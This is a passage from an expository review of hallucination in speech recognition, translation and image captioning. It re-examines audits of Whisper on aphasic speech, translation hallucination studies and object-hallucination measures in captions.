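A hospital or court transcribing a recording has no reference transcript, so it can't use WER, SHALLOW or any judge that compares two texts. A detector that works without a reference could run alongside the recogniser and mark suspicious passages for someone to check against the audio. It could also trigger a second attempt with different settings. A company could use it to track how often its system fabricates text, without paying people to listen to samples.

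The decoder-state detector would be less useful where fabrication is rare. On the HALAS test set, it finds two-thirds of the hallucinated transcripts, and its published scores imply that it wrongly flags about 8.6% of the clean ones. If it performed equally well on 10,000 ordinary transcripts, of which 1% contained a fabrication (roughly the rate in Koenecke and colleagues' audit), it would correctly flag 67 and wrongly flag about 850. About one in 14 flagged transcripts would contain a fabrication, compared with one in 100 chosen at random, but the detector would miss 33 transcripts with fabrications. The false-alarm rate might be lower on ordinary speech, since HALAS consists of difficult clips, but Jasiński and colleagues did not test this.

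The detector also needs the decoder's internal values. Anyone who runs Whisper on their own computer can read them, but a customer who receives only text from a transcription service would depend on the provider to run the detector.

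## Audits of transcripts of recorded speech

An audit runs a recogniser on unaltered recordings of real speech and compares the transcripts with what people said. Koenecke and colleagues took their recordings from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews with people who have aphasia and a control group who don't. Aphasia is a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Interviewers asked everyone to talk about their lives, retell a fairy tale or describe a series of pictures. The archive licenses the recordings for research only, so Whisper's training data probably didn't include them.

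The audit covered 437 speakers and nearly 40 hours of English speech, cut into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each. Koenecke and colleagues ran every segment through OpenAI's online Whisper service twice, once in April 2023 and once in May. A program picked out the segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and contained more words than the human transcript. They expected Whisper to produce much the same text each time where it transcribed real speech, but different text where it fabricated. People checked the selected segments and confirmed fabrication in 187, or 1.4% of the total.

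The 187 segments produced 312 transcripts with invented text, so the invented text must have appeared in both of Whisper's runs for 125 segments and in only one run for the other 62. These 312 were 1.2% of all transcripts.

Both rates are too low, by an unknown amount. If Whisper invented the same sentence twice, the program detected no difference and skipped the segment. Stock phrases are presumably the most likely to come out the same way twice, so the audit may have missed more of them than of the stranger passages. It could also miss an invented sentence that replaced a spoken one of the same length. Koenecke and colleagues also excluded transcripts in other languages, although one of these transcripts repeats a phrase in Chinese and ends with the Chinese words for "thanks for watching".

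"Careless Whisper" classed 38% of 312 hallucinated transcripts as harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, invented names, relationships or health conditions in 13%, and "false authority", such as the language of YouTubers or links to websites, in 8%. When one speaker described calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". The categories also include much milder text, such as "That's my daughter" (an invented relationship) and "Thank you for watching!" (false authority). The 38% is better read as the share of fabrications that touch on a sensitive subject than as the share likely to hurt someone.

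The risk of fabrication grows with the length of a recording. In *Psychotic Whisper*, a 2024 Language Log blog post about the audit, the linguist Mark Liberman calculated that at a rate of 1% per segment, an interview of 100 segments has only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no fabrication. This assumes that fabrications occur independently. One reader replied that they probably cluster, with most interviews nearly free of them and a few noisy ones containing many. The published rates are per segment, not per speaker, so they don't show whether fabrications cluster.

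### Aphasia and pauses

Whisper fabricated text for 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group (p = 0.019). The gap remained when Koenecke and colleagues matched the two groups on age, gender, race and education.

Their explanation was that people with aphasia pause more, and that Whisper writes text over the background noise in the pauses. They used a voice activity detector to measure the non-vocal share of each segment, meaning the proportion of its duration without detectable speech. It averaged 41% for speakers with aphasia and 15% for controls. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict whether a segment would produce a fabrication:

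log(p / (1 − p)) = −6.447 + 0.951s + 0.056w + 0.368a + other terms

Here p is the probability of fabrication, s is the non-vocal share (from 0 to 1), w is the number of words spoken, and a is 1 for a speaker with aphasia and 0 otherwise. The other terms cover age, education and similar attributes. Raising a variable by one unit multiplies the odds of fabrication by e to the power of its coefficient. The non-vocal share and the number of words were significant at the 5% level, and aphasia only at the 10% level.

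Pauses have a smaller effect in the equation than the explanation suggests. Raising the non-vocal share from 15% to 41% multiplies the odds by e^(0.951 × 0.26), or about 1.28. But speakers with aphasia also said fewer words per segment, 12 on average against 16, which multiplies the odds by about 0.80. These two effects almost cancel, leaving the coefficient for aphasia itself, which multiplies the odds by 1.44, close to the observed difference between the groups.

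Comparisons within each group also show little effect:

| Speakers | Non-vocal share, segments with fabrication | Non-vocal share, other segments |
|---|---|---|
| With aphasia | 42.4% | 40.6% |
| Control group | 16.2% | 15.4% |

When Koenecke and colleagues pooled all the speakers, the gap in non-vocal share was wider, at 29% against 26%. More than half of that gap arises because speakers with aphasia, who pause more, supplied 49% of the segments with fabrications but only 41% of all segments. In the appendix, once the groups are matched, aphasia is significant but the non-vocal share no longer is. The number of non-vocal seconds remains significant, but longer segments tend to contain more non-vocal seconds and also give Whisper more chances to make errors.

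Segment length also affects the comparison between the groups. Segments averaged 15.5 seconds for speakers with aphasia and 7.8 seconds for controls. Per hour of audio, the published averages imply about 4.0 segments with fabrications for speakers with aphasia and 5.6 for controls, which reverses the ranking. Per thousand words spoken, they imply about 1.4 for speakers with aphasia and 0.8 for controls. The per-word comparison probably matters most to someone reading the transcript, and it is the least favourable to Whisper.

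The same team studied longer recordings in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026). They used transcripts made in October 2023 of 6,185 AphasiaBank segments, each covering a speaker's full turn. Whisper fabricated text in 56 segments, 53 of them from speakers with aphasia. The rate was 1.2% for speakers with aphasia and 0.2% for controls, even though the control segments were nearly twice as long. The team's regression again linked fabrication to aphasia and to non-vocal share, and also to background noise.

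Mei and colleagues' results are stronger evidence of a disparity between speakers with aphasia and control speakers, but their method probably exaggerates it. They listened for fabrications only in 1,198 segments that scored badly on measures such as insertions and character errors. Four invented words would raise the insertion rate by four percentage points in the average control segment, which had 100 words, but by 15 points in the average segment from a speaker with aphasia, which had 27. The search was therefore more likely to find fabrications in the transcripts of groups that spoke in shorter segments.

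The overall rate of 0.9% cannot be compared directly with the earlier 1.4%, because it includes cases where Whisper wrote text in another language, which the first audit excluded. These made up 35 of the 56 cases, and without them the rate would be about 0.3%.

### Whether only OpenAI's recogniser fabricated text

Koenecke and colleagues also tested two Google systems and services from Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and found no comparable fabrications. They concluded that hallucination was "currently" a concern specific to OpenAI, and suggested that the other companies might not be using advances in generative language models in the same way.

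All of these zeros come from the 187 segments on which Whisper had failed, and another recogniser might well fail on different ones. A rival that fabricated text for 1.4% of segments, independently of where Whisper did, would have about a 7% chance of producing no fabrications in all 187. At a rate of 0.3%, the chance would be 57%. The six clean results make it very unlikely that all the rivals were as prone to fabrication as Whisper, but they don't rule out fabrication by any of them.

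Mei and colleagues also report fabrications only from Whisper, but for the other five services they relied on spot checks of transcripts that looked risky. HALAS annotators have since found hallucinations in the output of three Nvidia recognisers, so the problem isn't confined to OpenAI. How often the commercial services fabricated text in 2023 remains unknown.

In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues reran Whisper on the 187 segments for which it had fabricated text that spring, and it did so again for only 12. They credited updates that OpenAI had made in late November. Some decline is expected when researchers retest cases chosen for having failed, but chance can't explain a fall this large. In the spring, when Whisper fabricated text for a segment in one run, it did so again in the other about 80% of the time.

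The retest can't show whether the updated system had started to fail on other segments. To check this, Koenecke and colleagues ran the system on 250 segments, which they describe as a random sample, and found one new fabrication. One case in 250 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, higher than the original 1.4%. The sample contained 212 segments from speakers with aphasia, about twice as many as a random draw should give.

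Whisper is still widely used. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports about 4.6 million monthly downloads of Whisper large-v3 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, compared with 568,000 for Nvidia's Parakeet.

### Many recognisers, many kinds of speech

AphasiaBank holds one kind of conversation. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* reports hallucination error rates (HER) for about 20 recognisers on 13 collections of speech, using up to 1,000 items from each and GPT-4o mini as the judge. These are some of the results:

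| Recogniser | Design | Audiobooks | Medical | Supreme Court | Air traffic | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | Encoder-decoder | 0.3% | 4.5% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 49.8% |
| Whisper tiny | Encoder-decoder | 1.7% | 16.8% | 31.6% | 63.9% | 90.2% |
| SeamlessM4T large | Encoder-decoder | 0.5% | 27.4% | 30.0% | 62.3% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Language model with audio encoder | 0.7% | 22.8% | 37.1% | 35.7% | 46.7% |
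| HuBERT | Encoder only | 0.1% | 12.0% | 20.4% | 11.0% | 100.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Encoder only | 0.0% | 13.7% | 14.8% | 19.6% | 96.5% |

The adversarial recordings contain noise that researchers designed to make recognisers fail. The others are ordinary recordings or simulations of real tasks.

Every recogniser in the table does well on audiobooks and much worse elsewhere. To describe this pattern with a number, the paper measures how far each collection lies from LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection. It feeds both into a model and compares the average internal values at each of its L layers:

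CMD = (1/L) × Σ ‖E[hₗˢ] − E[hₗᵗ]‖²

Here hₗˢ and hₗᵗ are the values at layer l for LibriSpeech and for the other collection, E is the average over recordings, and CMD is the central moment discrepancy. The correlation between this distance and the rise in HER was 0.91.

That correlation was calculated from about a dozen collections, and WER correlates with the distance almost as strongly. The result mostly shows that recognisers make more errors of every kind on speech that differs from audiobooks. It is also weak evidence of how unfamiliar the speech was to Whisper, which was trained on internet audio and not specifically on LibriSpeech. HuBERT's developers, by contrast, fine-tuned the tested version on LibriSpeech.

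Larger versions of Whisper had lower rates, but the improvement from the medium version to large-v3 was small. On GLOBE, a collection of accented speech, HER fell from 50.6% for the tiny version (39 million parameters) to 3.1% for the medium version (769 million). The large-v3 version, which has twice as many parameters as the medium one, scored 2.5%. On air-traffic speech, the medium version scored 18.2% and large-v3 scored 17.6%.

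The researchers also altered 1,000 clips while keeping the words intelligible, by changing the speed by up to 10%, shifting the pitch by up to two semitones or adding faint white noise. For Whisper and SeamlessM4T, changes in pitch and speed raised both WER and HER by about 242%, and white noise raised them by about 142%. For wav2vec 2.0, HER rose by only 50%. These are relative increases, so a recogniser that starts with a low rate can show a large percentage rise from a few extra errors.

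### Garbled text counted as hallucination

HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 have no decoder that continues from its own text, so they should fabricate less. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* supports this by dividing HER by WER, which gives the encoder-only models the lowest ratios on several collections. But this ratio favours recognisers that make many ordinary errors. On conversational clips from YouTube, it is 0.14 for wav2vec 2.0 and 0.51 for Whisper large-v3, although their HERs are fairly close, at 6.2% and 7.9%. The ratios differ mainly because wav2vec 2.0 has nearly three times Whisper's WER.

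HuBERT has the lowest HER of any recogniser in the main results on air-traffic speech and on the YouTube clips, but its HER on medical consultations is more than twice that of Whisper large-v3.

The adversarial results raise doubts about what the judge counted as hallucination. On these recordings, HuBERT's HER is 100% and its WER is 109.8%. When the judge had separate labels for phonetic errors, repetition and grammatical errors, it used none of them for HuBERT's output. HuBERT labels sound frame by frame, so it seems much more likely to have produced strings of wrong letters and half-words than a fluent invention every time.

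The judge's instructions would lead it to call such strings hallucinations. They define the category to include words "entirely absent in the ground truth", which fits any badly garbled word, and they include no label for gibberish. Frieske and Shi had required low perplexity for this reason. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. Its automatic classifier assigned the "content" category, meant for invented meaning, to 56% of the words that wav2vec 2.0 inserted when transcribing damaged recordings, but the paper describes those insertions as phonetic garble.

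Audits can also count mishearings as hallucinations. In one of the legal recordings in *Lost in Transcription*, a speaker cites "patel para thirty eight" and a page number, which Whisper transcribes as "How much is the tail?" In a medical recording, SeamlessM4T outputs "What about Erasmus?" for "probably i i had asthma". The human annotator labelled both as hallucinations, but "the tail" sounds like "patel" and "Erasmus" sounds like "asthma". Under the phonetic rule used for HALAS, at least part of each output would count as an ordinary error.

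The check against human annotators doesn't remove these doubts. The judge's agreement with a human annotator was 0.60, while agreement between two annotators was 0.71, and neither figure corrects for chance. The 500 items came almost entirely from outputs with a WER above 60%, and the researchers had shuffled 50 of the transcripts to create artificial hallucinations, so the agreement is weak evidence of how well the judge labels transcripts that are mostly right. The gap between 0.3% and 17.6% for Whisper large-v3 is too wide for labelling alone to explain, but the rates for encoder-only models on adversarial audio shouldn't be read as rates of fabrication.

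### Accents, impairments and newer models

Ginjala and colleagues compared nine recognisers, five of them built on large language models, on English spoken with different accents. They measured insertions as a percentage of the words in the reference transcript. For 511 sentences read by people with Indian accents, the rate was 3.22% for Whisper small, 1.53% for Whisper medium and 9.62% for Whisper large-v3. The rates for all five recognisers built on language models were below 3.1%. Whisper large-v3 had much lower rates for American (0.96%) and Canadian (0.52%) accents.

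Of the 495 words that large-v3 inserted, 43% belonged to loops, such as "the 1st day of the 1st day of", and 48% were classed as syntactic completions. Only 9.3%, about 46 words, counted as content, and some of those look like mishearings, such as "go and see what happens" for "grow sea monkeys". A single long loop can add dozens of insertions, so the 9.62% may come from a few sentences. The result is good evidence that large-v3 fails in an unusual way on some Indian-accented speech, but weak evidence that it often invents content.

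This result counts against the ranking suggested by the equations at the start, in which adapted language models would fabricate most. Ginjala and colleagues caution that the recognisers learned from different data, so they can't attribute the difference to the decoders alone. They also report that all nine recognisers had their highest WER for Black speakers in a separate collection where everyone read the same prompts, but they don't break this disparity down into fabrication and other errors.

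Recognisers built on language models can still hallucinate often on difficult audio. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* reports low hallucination rates for Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral-3B on VoxPopuli, a multilingual collection of European Parliament speeches, but rates of up to 20% on CallHome, a collection of telephone conversations.

*When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) tests models on speech from people with dysarthria, a condition that makes speech slurred or hard to control. It counts an output as a hallucination if its word error rate is above 100%. The share of outputs that met this criterion ranged from 2.6% for Voxtral-Small to 27.9% for Audio Flamingo 3. But Audio Flamingo 3 often began its answer with "The spoken content of the audio is", which inflated the number of words.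 Giving it the speaker's diagnosis almost eliminated this preamble and cut the rate to 2.9%. The same information raised the rate for another model, Gemma-4-4B Think, from 3.9% to 17.5%. Some models also switched to German or Chinese when the speech was severely distorted.

A very high word error rate (WER) doesn't always mean fabrication. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025), an audit of Dutch speech recognition for older adults, prints ten of the 50 outputs with the highest WERs, all at least 200%, and classes five of the ten as apparent mishearings.

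Disfluency isn't a reliable warning sign either. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026), the speaker with the most interruptions, repetitions and filled pauses, 111 in five minutes, had about an average number of errors. Most of his disfluencies were "uh" or "um", and CrisperWhisper, the study's recogniser, transcribed 93% of those correctly across all speakers. The study had only 13 speakers and counted all errors, not just hallucinations, but it gives a reason to separate disfluent speech from silence, since an "um" is still speech for the recogniser to transcribe.

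### Evidence about causes

In real recordings, the possible causes of fabrication tend to occur together. Someone with severe aphasia may pause for longer, speak less clearly and leave sentences unfinished. A telephone call has more noise and interruptions than an audiobook, and different vocabulary. Researchers can use regression to adjust for the features they measured, but the result may change when they measure a feature differently, as happened when Koenecke and colleagues switched between measuring non-vocal time as a share of the recording and in seconds.

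In many of the examples that Koenecke and colleagues print, Whisper transcribes the speech almost perfectly and then adds an invented sentence at the end. The problem seems to be more that Whisper keeps generating text after the speech ends than that it misrecognizes the speech. They also connect phrases such as "Thank you for watching!" to reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos. But OpenAI reportedly did that to produce training text for GPT-4, so the reports don't establish what Whisper was trained on.

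Audits are more useful for ruling out simple explanations than for establishing causes. Long pauses can't be necessary for fabrication, because 95 of the 187 segments with fabricated text came from control speakers, and those 95 were on average only 16% non-vocal. Using a large language model as the decoder can't be enough to produce a high rate of fabrication, because Ginjala and colleagues found low insertion rates for such systems on accented speech. To test whether a pause causes Whisper to fabricate a sentence, researchers have to add or remove the pause and keep the rest of the recording the same.

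## Audits of translations and captions

Whisper fabricated text in roughly 1% of the segments that Koenecke and colleagues tested. In translation between widely used languages, fabrication is so much rarer that a random sample is almost useless for studying it. At a rate of one sentence in 5,000, a reader would expect to find two fabrications in 10,000 translated sentences.

### Searching 1.3 million translations

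In 2022, Guerreiro and colleagues looked for hallucinations in translations where they expected to find them. They took 5.8 million pairs of German and English sentences and trained a conventional encoder-decoder system on two-thirds of them. They removed noisy pairs from the remaining third and had the system translate the German sentences that were left, about 1.3 million. They then ran several automatic detectors over the translations and selected 3,415 that at least one detector had marked as suspicious. Professional translators labelled each one.

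Even in this sample, 2,048 translations (60%) were correct, 1,073 contained lesser errors, and 294 (9%) were hallucinations, including the sentences about aporia and the hotel in Stockholm quoted earlier. The 9% is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use, because the sample was chosen to be bad. The 294 hallucinations are about 0.02% of all 1.3 million translations, but that is a minimum, since the translators read fewer than 0.3% of the output. Earlier studies had reported rates of 0.2% to 2%, but on noisier data or with weaker systems.

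The best detector that needed no reference translation was the average log-probability of the output, the same measure of confidence that Whisper uses. It did about as well as COMET, a trained quality metric that needs a reference. COMET-QE, its reference-free version, found fewer than half as many hallucinations and missed almost all the fully detached ones. A program that counted repeated phrases raised no false alarms but caught only 32 of the 86 oscillatory hallucinations.

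This differs from speech recognition, where Whisper often assigns high confidence to invented text. A weakness of the comparison is that the detectors under test were also used to choose the sample, so hallucinations that none of them flagged could not be counted.

Guerreiro and colleagues also tried to repair the bad translations. They took 200 low-confidence translations and generated ten alternatives for each by randomly switching off parts of the network. When they used COMET-QE to pick the best alternative, the share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the number of hallucinations fell to about a third. The system could therefore translate most of these sentences correctly, although its first attempt was often wrong.

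Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to repair. The 118 in the sample included only 44 different texts. Whisper similarly repeats a few stock phrases.

### Languages with little training data

German and English have plenty of translated text for models to learn from. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023), Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues extended the search for hallucinations to M2M-100, a family of models that translate directly between 100 languages. They translated Wikipedia sentences between English and 32 other languages, in both directions, and grouped the languages by how much translated text was available for training. They also tested SMaLL100, a compact model trained to imitate the largest M2M model.

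| Model | Parameters | Low-resource, average | Low-resource, median | Mid-resource, average | High-resource, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.005% |
| M2M small | 418 million | 15.2% | 2.9% | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| M2M medium | 1.2 billion | 12.5% | 1.4% | 0.11% | 0.010% |
| M2M large | 12 billion | 11.2% | 2.2% | 0.03% | 0.000% |

The averages for low-resource languages are far above the medians because results were extremely poor in a few translation directions. In a separate test of translation between languages other than English, the medium model hallucinated on nearly half the sentences it translated from Romanian to Armenian and from Afrikaans to Zulu.

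To find detached translations, Guerreiro and colleagues scored each output by how much the source had contributed to it. They set the cut-off at the lowest 0.02% of scores on benchmarks for high-resource languages, to match rates in earlier work. Rates near 0.02% for these languages are therefore less informative, because they are partly built into the method. The cut-off can't explain why the rates for low-resource languages are hundreds of times higher.

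Hallucination rates also depended on the direction of translation. The small model hallucinated in 6.2% of translations out of English and 1.8% of translations into English. The medium model hallucinated in 4.1% and 2.3% respectively, so it did better than the small model out of English but slightly worse into English.

Detached text was more common in low-resource languages, while nearly all hallucinations in translations into English from better-resourced languages were loops. More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic language, and different models often produced the same toxic text for unrelated sentences.

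SMaLL100 has the fewest parameters but hallucinated much less than the other models in low-resource languages. Its decoder has only three layers instead of 12, and Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that this makes it depend more on the encoder. This would fit the idea that a powerful decoder can override weak evidence. But SMaLL100 also learned from equal amounts of text for each translation direction, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Its translations also weren't necessarily better overall.

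Medical text didn't consistently raise hallucination rates. For the same low-resource languages, the largest model hallucinated in 0.6% of sentences from medical texts related to COVID-19 and 1.0% of sentences from Wikipedia. Speech recognisers, however, did much worse on medical consultations than on audiobooks. One likely reason is that recorded consultations contain interruptions and unclear speech as well as medical vocabulary, while written medical text adds only the vocabulary.

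### Language models as translators

Both of those studies mainly describe systems built only for translation, but developers now often use large language models instead. The best recent measurement for these models comes from Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*. They tested ALMA-7B-R, a language model fine-tuned for translation, on half a million English news sentences per language, after filtering out noisy ones.

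| Target language | Hallucinations found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| German | 39 | 0.01% |
| Czech | 179 | 0.04% |
| Russian | 196 | 0.04% |
| Icelandic | 388 | 0.08% |
| Chinese | 2,192 | 0.46% |

Tang and colleagues used a model to predict, on a scale from 1 to 5, how similar each translation was in meaning to its source sentence, and counted the translations that scored 2.5 or below. Native speakers checked flagged translations from a separate set of sentences and found severe errors in 97% of the Chinese ones and 87% of the German ones. The counts therefore contain few false alarms, but nobody checked how many hallucinations scored above 2.5.

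Quotation marks, web addresses and phrases in capitals made hallucination more likely. The rate for Chinese was almost six times that for Icelandic, even though Chinese has far more text available, so the amount of text isn't the only factor.

In *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 5,435 difficult translation cases from English into 11 languages and tested 17 language models on them. According to Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation*, hallucinations were most frequent in Portuguese, Japanese and Vietnamese, and Chinese was less affected. This ranking may not hold for other models. Because the researchers built the test to expose failures, its results don't measure how often models hallucinate on everyday text.

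The detector that Tang and colleagues used would also miss a subtler kind of fabrication. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* describes a language model that translated "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" into Dutch as North Korea's programme. The addition may be right, but the English sentence doesn't name a country. The paper reports that a similarity score did not reliably detect small additions like this, because nearly all of the meaning is still correct.

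Language models also add text that is clearly not part of a translation. When asked to translate "1/3" into Japanese, one model replied that a fraction needs no translation, then offered a Japanese version anyway. Others refused to translate swearing, threats or copyrighted text. Refusals and explanations made up most of the faulty outputs in the public test data that the paper examined. The older kind of failure also still occurs, as in one Italian output that repeated "aspetta" ("wait") dozens of times.

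Hallucination rates are still high for languages with little written text. *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025) tested five language models on translation between Bangla and Sylheti, a related language spoken in Bangladesh and north-eastern India. Annotators read translations of 200 sentences in each direction. They typically found hallucinations in 15% to 17% of outputs with standard prompts and in 12.6% to 13.8% with a prompt that included guidance about Sylheti. They also counted content inconsistent with the source as hallucination, so some of these cases may be ordinary mistranslations.

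*Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) describes even worse results when language models translated Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages, into English. For medical conversations, the models often invented the output for the entire set. Some of the text stayed on topic or was based on one key word in the source. Much of it had religious themes, and some was racist, sexist or violent. The analysis was preliminary and covered some of the lowest-scoring systems, so it gives no rate, but it shows that translating into English does little to prevent hallucination when a model has very limited ability in the source language.

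*HAT* now provides better data on where the invented words occur. Professional translators marked them in 350,959 translations across 38 language pairs, with roughly 8,000 to 10,000 per pair. Even that is a small sample for the rarest cases, because at the rate Tang and colleagues found for German, a random sample of 10,000 translations would contain about one hallucination.

### Translating speech

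For speech translation, quality scores are easier to find than fabrication rates. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 systems on 13 language pairs, under conditions that included noise, hesitation and long recordings. Cascades, which transcribe the speech and then translate the transcript, were the most reliable overall. The evaluation gave the maximum penalty to output in the wrong language, but otherwise a low score could reflect an invention, an omission or clumsy wording. If the recogniser in a cascade invents a sentence, the translation system receives it as ordinary text and cannot check it against the recording.

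*Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* labels the 5% of speech translations with the lowest quality scores as hallucinations. It trains its detectors on these labels, but they don't measure how often the models fabricate, because the rate would be 5% regardless of the system's quality.

Simultaneous translation, in which a system starts before the source sentence is complete, can also lead a model to invent text, since it may guess what comes next. *LLMs Can Achieve High-quality Simultaneous Machine Translation as Efficiently as Offline* (2025) measures invented text as the share of translated words that a program can't match to any source word. A faithful translation can also contain such words, for example when English requires an article that Chinese doesn't have. This rate is per word, so it isn't comparable with the sentence rates above.

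### Objects that fit the scene

A caption can be mostly right and still name an object that isn't in the photograph. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues tested models that wrote one short sentence per photograph and found this error in 7.4% to 17.7% of captions, depending on the model. The rate for one model, TopDown, rose from 8.4% to 11.3% when the test photographs contained combinations of objects that were absent from the training captions.

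The invented objects usually suited the scene. Furniture accounted for 20% to 50% of them, and nearly every model invented dining tables more than any other object, often after words such as "sitting" or "on top of". Models added a sink to a kitchen and a surfboard to a beach. They tended to add laptops to captions for pictures of cats and chairs to those for dogs.

To see where these guesses came from, Rohrbach and colleagues trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. For a plate of food with no fork, a captioning model wrote "broccoli and a fork". The language model's top prediction for the last word was "fork", while the image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. Across several versions of the TopDown model, those that hallucinated more made errors closer to the language model's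 predictions. This supports the idea that captioning models rely on a strong language prior when visual evidence is weak, although it's a correlation among a handful of models.

Training TopDown to maximise CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions, raised its CIDEr score but also raised the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image from 8.4% to 13.6%.

An invented word can also change what follows it. When Rohrbach and colleagues blocked TopDown from naming absent objects, the words after the blocked one differed from the original caption 47.3% of the time. In some of the original captions, naming a cat that wasn't in the image had led the model to name a chair that wasn't there either.

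### Short and long captions

Newer models can write a paragraph about a picture, and the wording of the request affects how much they invent, as it did for LLaVA. Nguyen and colleagues gave two other models different prompts for the same COCO photographs. Each cell gives the results for two wordings of the request:

| Model | Request | Mentioned objects that are absent (CHAIRᵢ) | Captions with an absent object (CHAIRₛ) |
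|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Short | 2.4%, 5.0% | 3.1%, 6.5% |
| InstructBLIP | Detailed | 27.0%, 25.8% | 60.9%, 59.1% |
| mPLUG-Owl | Short | 22.8%, 23.0% | 60.6%, 61.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl | Detailed | 26.0%, 24.3% | 71.4%, 66.3% |

The table is useful for comparing short captions with long ones, but both models date from 2023, so it isn't a guide to the best captioning systems of 2026. As with LLaVA, the extra chances for error in a long caption can't fully explain InstructBLIP's rise. If each object mentioned had a constant 2.4% chance of being absent from the image, a caption would need to mention about 38 objects to have a 61% chance of including an absent one.

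mPLUG-Owl doesn't fit this pattern, since it did badly even when asked to be brief. It may have written long captions regardless of the request, but that would need a count of the words to confirm.

Rohrbach and colleagues had found no clear link between a model's average caption length and its hallucination rate. This is consistent with the later result, because they compared different models whose captions were all short, averaging about nine words. They also noticed that invented objects came late, at around the sixth word, but objects in short English captions often come late anyway, after words such as "a group of people sitting around".

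*Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) made a fairer comparison by plotting real and invented objects separately. In detailed captions of 300 COCO photographs, real objects became less frequent as the caption went on, while invented ones became more frequent. Both declined in roughly the last tenth of the caption, where models tend to describe the scene's atmosphere instead of its contents.

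Invented objects may appear late in a caption because the model mentions the easy objects first and has only uncertain ones left, or because an early invention makes later ones more likely. To test the second explanation, Peng and colleagues generated five candidates for a caption's second sentence, used an object detector to find one with no invented objects, and let the model continue from there. The later sentences then contained fewer invented objects and more real ones. Doing this only at the third sentence had a similar effect.

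This is better evidence than the position of the errors alone, because only the text changed, not the photographs. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of the invented object, since the replacement sentence may have differed in other ways, such as being plainer or more closely tied to the picture.

Repeating the correction at every sentence reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object from 52.7% to 33.5% on a standard test. Since about a third of the captions still contained one, earlier errors seem to be only part of the problem, although the detector's mistakes and the limit of five candidates could explain some of the remaining errors.

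### Video and sound

There is much less evidence about captions for video and sound. An audit would need a full list of the events or sounds in each clip, comparable to COCO's object labels for photographs. Such lists are harder to agree on, because one listener may hear a door where another hears a footstep.

Sign language translation, which turns video into sentences, provides the closest evidence on hallucination in video captioning. *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation* (2025) cites a manual analysis in which a model's translations often had little connection to the signing. It also cites later work in which severe hallucination was more common in models trained without glosses (written labels for individual signs). Glosses give a model an intermediate step that it can tie to the video. These findings support a general concern about weak links between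 video and text, but they don't show how often video captioners report events that never happened.

### Why the rates differ

The rates for translation and captioning differ by a factor of several thousand at the extremes:

| Task | What counts as a hallucination | Share of outputs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| English news into German | Meaning very far from the source | 0.01% | Tang and colleagues |
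| English news into Chinese | Meaning very far from the source | 0.46% | Tang and colleagues |
| Low-resource languages, largest M2M model | Detached text or loops | 11.2% | Guerreiro and colleagues |
| Short captions, InstructBLIP | At least one absent object | 3.1–6.5% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Detailed captions, InstructBLIP | At least one absent object | 59.1–60.9% | Nguyen and colleagues |

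Part of the gap comes from the definitions. A caption counts as a hallucination if it includes one invented object, such as a bench, while a translation with one invented phrase usually doesn't count. Under the caption rule, the translation that inserted North Korea would count, and the rates for German and Chinese would rise. These studies don't show by how much, because researchers didn't check a random sample of translations for small additions.

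Length explains another part of the difference. The translation rates are per sentence, and a detailed caption has several sentences. If a caption has five, each with the same independent chance of naming an absent object, a 60% rate per caption corresponds to about 17% per sentence, still far above the rates for German and Chinese. Short captions also have higher rates than those translations, though the stricter counting rule could account for some of that.

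Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that hallucination is rarer in translation than in other kinds of text generation because translation is more closed-ended. The source sentence determines most of what the translation should say and roughly how long it should be. A request for a detailed image description leaves both open, so the model may keep writing after it has named the objects it can identify with confidence.

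But openness can't be the whole explanation. Translating English into Tamil is no more open than translating it into German, yet hallucination rates are much higher for low-resource languages. The task limits what a model writes only if the model can use the input well enough to follow it.

InstructBLIP's detailed captions mentioned only 71.3% of the objects present in the images, and about a quarter of the objects they mentioned were absent. The model invented objects while leaving out real ones, although some of those it missed may have been small or hard to see. After Nguyen and colleagues trained it with a reward for naming the right objects, its captions still mentioned 70.2% of the objects present, but the share of captions with an absent object fell from 59.1% to 17.8%. The request was just as open as before, so here too a large part of the original rate was due to the model and not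 to the task.

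## Experiments that remove or corrupt the input

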